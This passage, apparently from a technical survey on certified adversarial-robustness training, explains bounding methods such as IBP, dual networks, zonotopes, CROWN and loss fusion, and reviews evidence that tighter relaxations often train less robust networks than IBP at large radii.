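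The finished MNIST network had a clean error of 1.80%, a PGD error of 4.11% and a verified error of 5.82% at ε = 0.1. With ordinary training, the same architecture had a clean error of 1.07%, but PGD raised it to 81.68% and the dual bound certified no images. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, certified training raised the clean error from 9.36% to 21.73%, and the verified error was 34.53%. The bound was tightest on a dataset of human activity recordings, where a network with one hidden layer had a verified error of 21.90% and a PGD error of 21.52%.

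Most of the ReLUs in the trained MNIST network were stable, and 90% of the ReLUs in the last hidden layer were inactive. Stable ReLUs make the bound tighter and faster to compute, because the last sum in J runs only over unstable ReLUs. Many convolutional filters had nearly all their weights at zero, and some were entirely zero.

Wong and Kolter also considered bounding each layer by plain intervals, which is the idea behind IBP, and rejected it. In a random network with four hidden layers and a radius of 0.05, one output actually ranged from 1.81 to 1.85. Their relaxation came close to this range, while the intervals gave −11.68 to 13.47. Wong and Kolter called the interval bounds "essentially vacuous" and of no particular use for robust classification. But they tested a network with random weights, and IBP training changes the weights until the intervals become narrow.

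### Estimating the bound with random projections

The absolute values in J take the most computation. A linear term such as $x^\top \hat\nu_1$ needs only one vector, because one can send x itself through the layers, but the sum ‖ν̂₁‖₁ needs every entry of ν̂₁ for every hidden neuron whose interval the method must compute. The amount of computation therefore grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons.

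Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, estimate these sums without computing their entries. They draw random vectors $R_1, \dots, R_r$ whose coordinates follow the standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. A weighted sum of independent Cauchy variables is again a Cauchy variable, and its scale is the sum of the absolute weights. Since the absolute value of a standard Cauchy variable has a median of 1,

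$$\|\nu\|_1 \;\approx\; \operatorname{median}\big(|\nu^\top R_1|, \dots, |\nu^\top R_r|\big).$$

The last term of J can be estimated in the same way, using the identity max(0, v) = (|v| + v)/2. Only the r random vectors and a few others now pass through the network, so for a fixed r the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of hidden units. The method also saves memory during backpropagation, because the gradient flows only through the entries that form the medians. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact computation ran out of memory at roughly 50,000 hidden units, while the projections handled more than four million in under a second.

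The median can be above or below the true sum, so the training loss only estimates an upper bound and can be lower than the worst-case loss. The certificates are still valid because Wong and colleagues compute J exactly after training, which takes much less memory since there are no gradients to store. For networks where even this is impossible, they use a different estimator to derive a bound that holds with high probability. On Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, 6,572 estimates must all be high enough. Taking the largest of ten estimates with 200 projections each for each one, and raising it by 28%, ensures this with 99% probability.

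Wong and colleagues consider the projections' effect on accuracy insignificant. With 50 projections, a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1 reached a verified error of 4.99%, compared with 4.48% when trained on the exact bound. They also observed that the noise from the projections narrows the gap between training and test error.

The same paper splits the derivation of the dual network into one piece per operation. A program can then assemble the dual of any architecture from these pieces, including residual networks, in which some connections skip over layers. This made it possible to train larger networks on CIFAR-10:

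| Network | Hidden units | Seconds per epoch | Radius | Clean error | Verified error | Verified error of cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6,244 | 48 | 2/255 | 38.91% | 52.75% | 39.35% |
| Large | 62,464 | 466 | 2/255 | 31.28% | 46.59% | 38.84% |
| Residual | 107,496 | 1,685 | 2/255 | 31.72% | 46.11% | 36.41% |
| Small | 6,244 | 48 | 8/255 | 72.24% | 79.25% | 71.71% |
| Large | 62,464 | 466 | 8/255 | 80.56% | 83.43% | 79.24% |
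| Residual | 107,496 | 1,685 | 8/255 | 71.33% | 78.22% | 70.95% |

This was a large improvement on the best earlier verified error at 2/255, which was 80%. The results at 8/255 were much weaker, and Gowal and colleagues soon reported 68.44% there with IBP. The large network, which has ten times as many hidden units as the small one, had a verified error six points lower at 2/255 but four points higher at 8/255. Wong and colleagues attribute this to the term ε‖ν̂₁‖₁, which works like a weight penalty of strength ε. They found that it drives many weights and whole filters to zero, leaving much of the networks' capacity unused.

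Their remedy is a cascade of networks. After training each network, they remove the images it can certify and train the next one on the rest. At test time the cascade returns the answer of the first network that can certify its own prediction. This lowers the verified error in every row of the table, but raises the clean error at the smaller radius, from 31.72% to 35.93% for the residual network at 2/255.

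### Zonotopes

In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) trained networks using abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. Each operation needs a rule, called an abstract transformer, that turns a set containing all possible inputs into a set containing all possible outputs. These rules compose, so a network made of operations with known rules automatically has a rule of its own. Mirman and colleagues' system, DiffAI, uses differentiable rules and trains the network on the resulting loss.

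One family of sets that suits this purpose is the zonotopes. A zonotope describes a vector of neurons by a centre μ plus error terms:

$$h = \mu + \sum_k e_k\, g_k, \qquad -1 \le e_k \le 1.$$

Each $e_k$ is an unknown number, and the vector $g_k$ specifies how strongly it moves each neuron. The input box is centred on the image and has one error term of size ε per pixel. Because all neurons share the same $e_k$, the zonotope represents how they vary together. An affine layer maps μ to Wμ + b and each $g_k$ to $Wg_k$, with no loss of precision. A neuron's interval is its centre value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its error coefficients.

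Stable ReLUs cost no precision either. For an unstable ReLU, DeepZ follows the line halfway between its two parallel lines and adds a new error term that covers the distance to both:

$$h = \lambda v - \frac{\lambda l}{2} - \frac{\lambda l}{2}\, e_{\text{new}}.$$

In the toy network, the inputs a and b are themselves error terms, and both ReLUs have λ = ½ and l = −2. The hidden neurons become

$$h_1 = \tfrac12(a+b) + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e_3, \qquad h_2 = \tfrac12(a-b) + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 e_4.$$

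Their sum is a + 1 + ½e₃ + ½e₄, which lies in [−1, 3], the same interval that backsubstitution gave. The results agree because Wong and Kolter's algorithm sends one vector through the network for each input coordinate and each unstable ReLU, and these vectors are the zonotope's error terms up to scaling. Both methods therefore have the same problem with large inputs and networks.

A hybrid zonotope limits the growth by giving each neuron j a private error in addition to the shared ones:

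$$h_j = \mu_j + \beta_j r_j + \sum_k e_k\, g_{kj}, \qquad -1 \le \beta_j, e_k \le 1.$$

No other neuron uses $\beta_j$, so one number $r_j \ge 0$ per neuron is enough to store all the private errors. At an affine layer, the shared errors pass through $W$ as before, while the private sizes $r_j$ pass through $|W|$, as the half-widths do in IBP. The hybrid zonotope reduces to IBP if all its errors are private and to an ordinary zonotope if they are all shared. hBox lies between the two. It starts with shared errors for the pixels, and at each unstable ReLU it replaces everything known about that neuron with the interval $[0, u]$, stored as a centre and a private error, so the number of error vectors never grows.

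The hybrid zonotope does not track which later neurons depend on the same private error. Suppose an unstable ReLU outputs some h between 0 and 2, and the next layer computes h + 5 and h + 3. Both values are positive, so their ReLUs are stable, and the difference between them is always 2. The hybrid zonotope gives each of the two neurons a separate private error of size 1 and therefore bounds the difference by [0, 4]. The backsubstitution form of hBox in the previous section cancels the coefficients of h before bounding the difference, so it gives exactly 2. Running forward with a fixed number of error vectors takes less computation but can give looser bounds.

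DiffAI offers several transformers that balance efficiency and precision differently. A follow-up by Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019), *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, added abstract layers, which act on the bounding set without changing the network's ordinary computation. In a hybrid zonotope, for example, an abstract layer can convert shared errors into private ones to save memory, or private errors into shared ones to preserve dependencies from that point on. The follow-up also introduced a small language for training objectives that combine ordinary and certified losses. Mirman and colleagues used these tools to train networks as large as ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100.

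In *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) said they trained with IBP instead partly because most such upper bounds are hard to optimise and scale.

### Dual variables that train with the network

Wong and Kolter set their multipliers by a fixed rule. Every feasible choice gives a valid bound, so one can also adjust the multipliers by gradient descent while the network trains. At about the same time as Wong and Kolter's work, *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) did this with a semidefinite bound for networks with one hidden layer.

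Let f be the amount by which a wrong class leads the correct one, so that the attacker wants f to be positive. Moving from x to another point of the box can raise f by at most ε times the largest ‖∇f‖₁ in the box. In a network with first-layer weights W and m hidden neurons, let v hold the differences between the two classes' output weights. The gradient of f is then $W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s$, where s contains the slopes of the activation functions, all between 0 and 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let the slopes vary freely and write the sum of absolute values as a maximum over a vector t. This gives

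$$f(x') \;\le\; f(x) + \varepsilon \max_{s \in [0,1]^m,\; t \in [-1,1]^d} t^\top W^\top \mathrm{diag}(v)\, s.$$

The maximisation resembles MAXCUT, the problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. MAXCUT is NP-hard but has a well-known semidefinite relaxation, and Raghunathan and colleagues use the same approach here. After a change of variables, they relax the matrix of all products of s and t in the way the previous section described, with diagonal entries of at most 1. The dual of this relaxation is

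$$\min_q \; D \cdot \mathrm{eig}^+_{\max}\big(M - \mathrm{diag}(q)\big) + \sum_i \max(q_i, 0),$$

where M is a D × D matrix built from the weights and eig⁺ₘₐₓ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all of them are negative. Every vector q gives a valid bound. The training objective adds this expression to the ordinary loss for each pair of classes and minimises over the weights and q together. The most expensive part of a step is finding one eigenvector, which standard iterative methods do quickly.

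This penalty depends on the weights but not on the image, so one computation covers the whole dataset. But s covers all possible slopes, so the bound cannot benefit from ReLUs that are stable around a particular image. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the method produced a network with a clean error of 4.2% and a verified error of 35%. Wong and Kolter's 5.82% came from a convolutional network, to which the semidefinite bound does not apply. When they trained the smaller networks that Raghunathan and colleagues had used, they got a lower verified error than the semidefinite method but a higher clean error. In a later paper, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang gave a tighter relaxation for ReLU networks of any depth and obtained meaningful guarantees for three networks that had not been trained with it.

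Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, use a second network to choose the dual variables. A predictor classifies the images, and a verifier computes a bound on how badly the predictor can violate the desired property. Both train together on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and this bound. Any values of the dual variables give a valid bound, so a poorly trained verifier can loosen the bound but not invalidate it. Dvijotham and colleagues reported better verified results than earlier methods on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with much shorter training times. To their knowledge, they also trained the first verifiably robust networks for CIFAR-10.

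### Linear bounds on any computation graph

By 2020, linear bounds existed for residual, recurrent and graph networks and for Transformers, but each architecture needed its own derivation and code. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) automated both in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. They call this family of methods linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA), and their library, auto_LiRPA, computes the bounds for PyTorch models.

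The library treats a model as a graph whose nodes are inputs, weights and operations. Each type of operation has a rule for bounding it by linear functions of its own inputs. In forward mode, the algorithm moves from the model's inputs to its output and stores two linear functions of the model's inputs for every node. Backward mode is backsubstitution for general graphs.

In a graph, one node can feed several others, so the order of replacement matters. The algorithm counts the operations that use each node and replaces the node only after all of them have passed their coefficients back. Suppose a skip connection subtracts the input v of a ReLU from its output, and v lies in [−2, 2]. The upper line of the ReLU is v/2 + 1. Adding the coefficient −1 from the skip connection gives 1 − v/2, which is at most 2, the true maximum. Bounding the two branches separately would give an upper bound of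 4.

Running backward mode for every hidden interval takes a lot of computation, so the library can also take these intervals from forward mode or from IBP. Using IBP intervals extends the CROWN-IBP bound to general graphs, and Xu and colleagues recommend this option for training because it is the most efficient.

The shape of the perturbation matters only in the last step, when the algorithm minimises or maximises a linear function over the allowed inputs, so the algorithm can handle sets other than the box. In one experiment, an attacker may replace up to six words of a sentence with synonyms from fixed lists. The linear bound is a constant plus one term per word, so for each word the algorithm looks up the synonym with the lowest term. Dynamic programming then finds the worst choice of words to replace. It goes through the sentence word by word, considers both keeping and replacing each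 word, and stores the lowest total so far for each number of replacements.

Xu and colleagues used this method to train sentiment classifiers and repeated the main runs with five random seeds. For six replacements, a Transformer's certified accuracy was 77.4% with the combined bound and 76.6% with IBP, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 points. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, reached 76.6% and 76.2%, but the standard deviations were about 1.5 points, so this difference means little.

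### Loss fusion

Even with hidden intervals from IBP, the backward pass carries one row per wrong class. If an ordinary pass takes time r and there are K classes, the bound takes on the order of K·r. That is tolerable for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but not for the 1,000 of ImageNet. Xu and colleagues removed the factor K by bounding the loss itself in place of the margins. The cross-entropy is the logarithm of

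$$S = 1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j},$$

so an upper bound on the single number S is enough. The function $e^{-m}$ is convex. On a known interval of m, it therefore lies below the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Replacing every exponential with its line turns the upper bound on S into one linear function of all the margins. Backsubstitution then needs a single row, and the cost falls to the order of r, as for IBP. They call this technique loss fusion.

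Fusion can also tighten the bound. Suppose two wrong classes have margins v and 2 − v, where v can be anywhere in [0, 2]. Each margin has a minimum of 0, so the usual method computes the cross-entropy with both margins at 0 and gets ln 3, or about 1.10, even though one margin is 2 whenever the other is 0. The fused calculation bounds each exponential above by the same linear function of its margin, with slope −0.43, so v cancels when the two bounds are added. This gives S ≤ 2.14 and a loss bound of 0.76, which is the exact worst case.

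Xu and colleagues prove that the fused bound is never looser if both calculations start from the same margin intervals. In training the intervals differ, because fusion takes them from IBP, whereas the usual method computes their lower ends by backsubstitution, which is often tighter. The theorem therefore does not establish which loss is lower in practice.

The savings are easier to establish. The table gives the time per epoch and the graphics memory used on CIFAR-10, measured on four graphics cards with the same batch size throughout.

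| Network | Ordinary training | IBP | Linear bounds without fusion | Linear bounds with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional | 11.9 s, 4.4 GB | 22.2 s, 7.1 GB | 56.1 s, 20.5 GB | 33.4 s, 10.3 GB |
| ResNeXt | 14.8 s, 4.7 GB | 32.4 s, 11.3 GB | 132.7 s, 43.7 GB | 55.8 s, 18.6 GB |
| WideResNet | 19.4 s, 7.2 GB | 43.7 s, 13.5 GB | out of memory | 74.8 s, 22.0 GB |
| DenseNet | 22.1 s, 6.6 GB | 54.4 s, 16.8 GB | out of memory | 90.8 s, 27.5 GB |

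On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, training without fusion ran out of memory for all four architectures. Training with fusion took three to five times as long as ordinary training. Xu and colleagues also trained a WideResNet on a version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels. At a radius of 1/255, its clean error was 83.77% and its verified error was 91.27%.

In these experiments the tighter bound trained better networks than IBP did. It lowered verified error by 2.0 to 2.9 points for the four architectures on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and by 0.7 to 1.4 points on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255. The lowest verified error on CIFAR-10 was 66.62%, for the seven-layer network, compared with 69.56% for IBP. That network used batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer. Wong and colleagues had warned that it loosens the bound by moving neurons towards zero, where their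 ReLUs are unstable. Xu and colleagues report that other groups could not easily reproduce the 68.44% that Gowal and colleagues had reported for IBP, and that a later attempt reached only 70.81%. The tighter bound is tight only in its final backward pass, and all its hidden intervals come from IBP.

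## Tightness, and the finding that it does not predict training success

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, training with the tighter bound produced better networks, consistent with the usual argument for tight bounds. In most comparisons at large radii, the looser bound has produced better networks. "Tighter" in these comparisons can mean either that one relaxation is provably tighter than another or that its bounds were measured to be tighter on a particular network.

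### Two meanings of tightness

A relaxation r₁ is strictly tighter than r₂ if its bounds are never looser, for any network and input box. Therefore, r₁ certifies every input that r₂ certifies. The word "strictly" is slightly misleading, because the bounds may be equal, as those of hBox and IBP were on the toy network. Jovanović and colleagues can prove such an order for only a few pairs, and their example is that hBox is strictly tighter than IBP. Neither IBP nor DeepZ is strictly tighter than the other, because the toy network had one margin that only IBP could certify and another that only DeepZ could.

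For the remaining pairs, they measure tightness by trying to certify a trained network's test images at 100 radii and plotting certified accuracy against the radius. Every relaxation's curve starts at the network's clean accuracy at radius zero, and a looser relaxation's curve falls sooner. Their measure of tightness is the area under the curve. For networks with standard training, the radii run from 0 to 0.07, so the largest possible area is 100% × 0.07, or 7. If a relaxation that certifies an image at one radius also certifies it at all smaller ones, the area is 100 times the average radius up to which it succeeds, with each image's radius capped at 0.07. On the MNIST convolutional network, this average is 0.0073 for IBP and 0.0336 for CROWN.

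The table gives the areas for three of their eight networks. The radii for the adversarially trained network go up to 0.4, which makes its areas larger, so values are comparable only within a column.

| Relaxation | MNIST, standard training | MNIST, PGD training at 0.3 | CIFAR-10, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 1.94 | 0.02 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 10.45 | 0.09 |
| CROWN-IBP bound | 2.15 | 8.85 | 0.04 |
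| DeepZ | 3.00 | 20.97 | 0.25 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 22.75 | 0.28 |

On all eight networks, CROWN has the largest area, DeepZ the second largest and IBP the smallest. The hBox and CROWN-IBP bounds fall between DeepZ and IBP, with hBox tighter on three networks and CROWN-IBP tighter on five.

None of the eight networks had certified training, which limits what the measurement can predict. On IBP-trained networks the ranking can reverse completely, as earlier sections described. The area depends on both the relaxation and the network, and certified training changes the network.

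### Why tighter should be better

The argument for training with a tighter relaxation has four steps. First, at any fixed weights, the tighter relaxation overestimates the worst-case loss by less. Second, some weights must therefore exist at which it certifies at least as many images as the looser one can at any weights. Third, training finds such weights, or weights nearly as good. Fourth, the advantage remains when a verifier checks the trained network on new images.

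For a pair with a provable order, the claim about the best weights is a theorem. Write CR(θ, ε, r) for the share of a fixed set of images that relaxation r certifies at radius ε when the network has weights θ. Jovanović and colleagues show that if r₁ is strictly tighter than r₂, then

$$\max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta, \varepsilon, r_1) \;\ge\; \max_\theta \mathrm{CR}(\theta, \varepsilon, r_2).$$

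The proof takes one line. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the best weights for r₁ and r₂. Then

$$\mathrm{CR}(\theta_2, \varepsilon, r_2) \;\le\; \mathrm{CR}(\theta_2, \varepsilon, r_1) \;\le\; \mathrm{CR}(\theta_1, \varepsilon, r_1).$$

The left inequality holds because r₁ certifies everything that r₂ certifies on the same network, and the right one holds because θ₁ is the best choice for r₁. By the same reasoning, the lowest certified loss under r₁ is no higher than the lowest under r₂.

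Jovanović and colleagues conclude that with a perfect optimiser, tightness would be the only thing that matters for such a pair. That is true in a narrow sense. The theorem does not cover comparisons of DeepZ or CROWN with IBP, which provide most of the contrary evidence. It also allows equality, so the tighter relaxation may gain nothing. They mention a result by Baader and others that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so the best result achievable with IBP is already very good if the network may be as large as necessary.

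Gradient descent also may not reach the maximum. On the dense MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, training with IBP produced weights at which IBP certified 74.0% of the test images. Since hBox is provably tighter, it certifies at least 74.0% at those same weights. Training with hBox, however, produced weights at which hBox certified only 57.0%, so it missed much better weights in the same architecture. Even the weights with the lowest loss may not certify the most images, because the loss is only a proxy for certified accuracy. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow on images that the relaxation already certifies.

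Generalisation adds another gap. The theorem holds for any fixed set of images, but researchers train on one set and report results on another, and the weights that are best for the training images may not be best for the test images.

Finally, the theorem assumes that each network is certified with the relaxation used to train it. If a complete verifier checks both networks instead, its result depends only on their weights, so the highest certified accuracy that any weights can reach is the same for both methods. The training relaxation then affects the result only by changing which weights training finds, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the tighter relaxation to lead to better ones.

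### The contrary finding

Jovanović and colleagues trace the contrary finding to Gowal and colleagues' 2018 IBP paper and list five later papers that also report it. Some of these suggest that tight relaxations may over-regularise the network or make the optimisation harder, while others only remark that tight relaxations did worse than expected. The early evidence came from comparing results across papers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues' verified error with IBP was almost ten points lower than the best that Wong and colleagues had reached with a single network trained on the dual bound. At 2/255 the dual bound was almost four points better, even though IBP had the help of a complete verifier. But the networks, schedules and verifiers all differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the relaxation.

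Jovanović and colleagues compared five relaxations on the same networks: a five-layer dense network and a three-layer convolutional one, plus a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. The table shows certified accuracy in percent, measured with the relaxation used to train each network. The radius is 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for SVHN and CIFAR-10.

| Relaxation | MNIST, dense | MNIST, conv. | Fashion-MNIST, dense | Fashion-MNIST, conv. | SVHN, conv. | CIFAR-10, conv. |
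|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 74.0 | 86.8 | 40.4 | 52.0 | 28.9 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 57.0 | 83.7 | 39.6 | 47.1 | 23.6 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP bound | 70.5 | 75.4 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 27.5 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 64.2 | 69.8 | 35.0 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 57.3 | 70.2 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 23.4 | out of memory |

IBP comes first in five of the six columns and trails the CROWN-IBP bound by 0.7 points in the sixth. On the MNIST convolutional network, it leads DeepZ and CROWN by about 17 points. But certified accuracy does not fall steadily as tightness rises. hBox is only one step tighter than IBP on the standard-trained MNIST network, yet it comes last on CIFAR-10 and on the dense MNIST network. The results support only the weaker claim that no tighter relaxation reliably beats IBP at these radii.

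A stronger verifier might change the ranking, since it could certify images that the training relaxation missed. But its certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under PGD, because no sound verifier certifies an image for which PGD has found an adversarial example. On the MNIST convolutional network, accuracy under PGD was 84.3% after training with CROWN and 84.5% after training with the CROWN-IBP bound, both below the 86.8% that IBP certified. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with the three tighter relaxations that fitted into memory reached between 25.9% and 28.7% under PGD, also below IBP's certified 29.0%. In these cases IBP training produced the more robust network, and better verification could not reverse the ranking. The ranking is less certain for the dense MNIST network, where the DeepZ-trained version was 77.9% accurate under PGD although DeepZ certified only 64.2%.

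Balauca and colleagues checked all their networks with the same complete verifier, MN-BaB, so their results are not just an artefact of certifying each network with its own relaxation. They used a small three-layer convolutional network with about 5,200 weights for MNIST and 6,800 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST at 0.3, IBP training gave a certified accuracy of 77.23%, compared with 70.55% for the CROWN-IBP bound, 66.69% for CROWN and 57.86% for hBox. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP reached 25.72%, CROWN 22.97% and the CROWN-IBP bound 22.66%.

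The finding that tightness does not predict training success concerns training with one relaxation from start to finish. CROWN-IBP, which starts with a tighter bound and moves to IBP during training, beat IBP by 0.4 to 7.5 points in four of the six settings that Jovanović and colleagues tested.

### Smaller radii

In a summary of the study, Jovanović (2022), in *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training*, wrote that tighter relaxations consistently lead to lower certified accuracy across a wide range of settings. The paper itself is more careful. In an appendix, Jovanović and colleagues note that the paradox rarely appears at small radii, and that they chose large ones for the main comparison because these show the differences most clearly. The change is easy to see for IBP and DeepZ on MNIST:

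| Radius | Dense, IBP | Dense, DeepZ | Convolutional, IBP | Convolutional, DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.5% | 92.5% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| 0.2 | 82.4% | 85.1% | 91.3% | 88.8% |
| 0.3 | 74.0% | 64.2% | 86.8% | 69.8% |

On the dense network, DeepZ is three points ahead of IBP at radius 0.1 and still ahead at 0.2, but ten points behind at 0.3. CROWN and the CROWN-IBP bound also beat IBP on this network at 0.1, with 91.6% and 90.6%. hBox is behind IBP on both networks at every radius, even though it is the relaxation that has been proven tighter.

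Tighter relaxations do not always train better networks, even at a small radius. On Fashion-MNIST at radius 0.1, the convolutional network did best with IBP, at 72.7%, while DeepZ reached 64.8%. On the dense network, DeepZ led with 70.2% against 67.9%. The Fashion-MNIST runs reused the settings that had worked best on MNIST, which may have suited some relaxations better than others.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, covered a wider range of radii on CIFAR-10. They reimplemented three methods: IBP, the CROWN-IBP bound without the move to IBP, and CAP, which gives the same bounds as DeepZ. Each method certified its own networks. Converted from their verified errors, the certified accuracies for their shallower network are:

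| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP bound | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% |
| 4/255 | 37.20% | 35.53% | 38.12% |
| 6/255 | 31.21% | 28.96% | 30.97% |
| 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% |
| 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% |

CAP leads IBP by almost seven points at 2/255, is roughly level with it at 6/255 and trails it by two points at 8/255. The CROWN-IBP bound loses its lead at a smaller radius, between 2/255 and 4/255. On SVHN at a radius of 0.01, CAP also leads IBP by almost seven points. On MNIST, the methods are within 1.5 points at 0.1, but at 0.3 IBP certifies 89.55% and CAP only 52.15%. At 0.4, CAP fails to train at all.

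The crossing points differ so much between datasets that no single radius separates the two regimes. Whether a radius is small or large depends on the dataset and the network. A radius of 0.1 is small on MNIST, but it is more than three times 8/255, which is large on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues saw a similar reversal within single training runs. The tighter bounds started with a lower loss than IBP while the radius was still small, but ended with less robust networks once it had reached 8/255.

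Xu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 do not fit this pattern. At 8/255, training with their linear bound with IBP intervals produced better networks than training with IBP, whereas the similar CROWN-IBP bound did worse than IBP in Lee and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used different architectures and training recipes, and either could explain the discrepancy.

### Depth and network size

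The result also depends on the network. Lee and colleagues trained a deeper CIFAR-10 network as well. At 2/255, its certified accuracy with IBP stayed within 0.1 points of the shallower network's. With the CROWN-IBP bound, certified accuracy rose from 49.85% to 53.78%, which extended the lead over IBP from five points to nine. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP still trailed IBP, but by 2.5 points instead of 4.4.

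Balauca and colleagues found that the ranking of CROWN and IBP on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 reversed between two networks. On their three-layer network, plain CROWN training gave 36.72% certified accuracy, one point less than IBP. On a five-layer network, CROWN reached 53.16% and IBP 45.36%. CROWN's clean accuracy was also higher, at 65.43% compared with 54.92%. The complete verifier certified every image that the IBP network classified correctly under attack, so the eight-point gap in certified accuracy reflects a difference in robustness, not a weakness of the verifier.

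They expect tightness to matter more in deeper networks because each layer's overestimation carries into the next and can grow exponentially. However, their experiment cannot separate depth from size, since the five-layer network has 281,000 weights, about 41 times as many as the three-layer one. Size probably contributes, because they saw a similar trend between two versions of the three-layer network on MNIST at 0.1. CROWN was 14 points behind IBP with 1,100 weights, but only about one point behind with 5,200. On a five-layer network with 166,000 weights, the two were nearly equal, at 95.95% for CROWN and 95.82% for IBP.

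Whether CROWN beats plain IBP at 2/255 also depends on whether both must train the same network. On the five-layer network CROWN wins by eight points, though MTL-IBP, which mixes the IBP loss with an adversarial loss, did slightly better still at 53.81%. But IBP needs much less computation, so it can train much larger networks. Balauca and colleagues quote 55.99% for plain IBP on a seven-layer network with 17.2 million weights, on which they consider CROWN training infeasible. Plain IBP therefore wins by three points if each method may use the largest network it can handle.

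### Unequal budgets and single runs

Jovanović and colleagues compared the five relaxations more evenly on some datasets than on others. On MNIST, they trained every network for 200 epochs, tuned the warm-up, ramp-up, learning rate, regularisation and final weight of the ordinary loss for each method, and tried several training radii. Unequal effort is therefore unlikely to explain IBP's lead of about 17 points over DeepZ and CROWN on the MNIST convolutional network.

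On CIFAR-10 they took each method's settings from earlier papers. IBP and the CROWN-IBP bound trained for 3,200 epochs, DeepZ and hBox for 240. The number of weight updates differed much less, because IBP used batches of 512 images and DeepZ batches of 50. With 50,000 training images, that is about 312,500 updates for IBP and 240,000 for DeepZ. IBP still trained on each image about 13 times as often. DeepZ and hBox also trained on estimates from 50 random projections instead of the exact bound. In Wong and colleagues' test on MNIST, the same number of projections had raised the verified error by about half a percentage point.

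On SVHN, IBP was trained for 22 times as many epochs as DeepZ, hBox and CROWN, with nearly nine times as many updates. Jovanović and colleagues report that longer training did not help the other three.

Other studies give some idea of how much the recipe matters. In the comparison of five relaxations, IBP leads DeepZ by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Lee and colleagues found that IBP led the equivalent CAP by only 2.1 points. Balauca and colleagues gave IBP and CROWN the same 160 epochs and found a difference of 2.75 points. The networks differ, so the effect of the budget cannot be measured exactly, but the direction of the result does not depend on the budget. Balauca and colleagues started all these CIFAR-10 networks from an initialisation designed for IBP, which makes CROWN's win at 2/255 more convincing.

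Random variation matters for the smaller differences. Jovanović and colleagues repeated only the IBP runs, with ten random seeds, because the other relaxations would have taken too long:

| Network, radius 0.3 | Reported | Mean of ten seeds | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, dense | 74.0% | 70.7% | 2.45 | 65.0–74.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 86.8% | 86.1% | 0.56 | 85.0–86.8% |
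| Fashion-MNIST, dense | 40.4% | 41.5% | 1.82 | 38.8–45.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 52.0% | 51.3% | 0.86 | 50.0–52.2% |

Both MNIST figures in the main comparison are the best of the ten, because the tuning had used that seed. On the dense MNIST network, the average IBP run is only 0.2 points better than the single run with the CROWN-IBP bound. That run also came from tuning, so comparing it with an average is somewhat unfair to IBP. But IBP's 3.5-point lead between two single runs is weak evidence when the standard deviation is 2.45. The CROWN-IBP bound's 0.7-point lead on the dense Fashion-MNIST network is just as uncertain. On the MNIST convolutional network, the gap of about 17 points is around 30 times the standard deviation of the IBP runs. The spread for DeepZ and CROWN is unknown, but it would have to be very large to account for that gap.

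The same contrast appears when the training recipe changes. Jovanović and colleagues repeated the MNIST comparison with four other initialisations, a different regulariser, doubled and halved learning rates, another optimiser, and 10, 30 or 50% of the training data. On the convolutional network, IBP stayed at least 15 points ahead of both DeepZ and CROWN in every case. Its lead was less stable on the dense network, where doubling the learning rate reduced IBP to 61.1% and left the CROWN-IBP bound almost unchanged at 70.3%, reversing their order.

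### What a single configuration hides

All these comparisons represent each training method by one configuration, but most methods can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Giving the ordinary loss more weight usually raises clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore argue that a fair comparison needs each method's whole Pareto front, which is the set of configurations that cannot improve on one measure without losing on the other. If researchers pick one point from each front, the ranking may reflect which points they picked.

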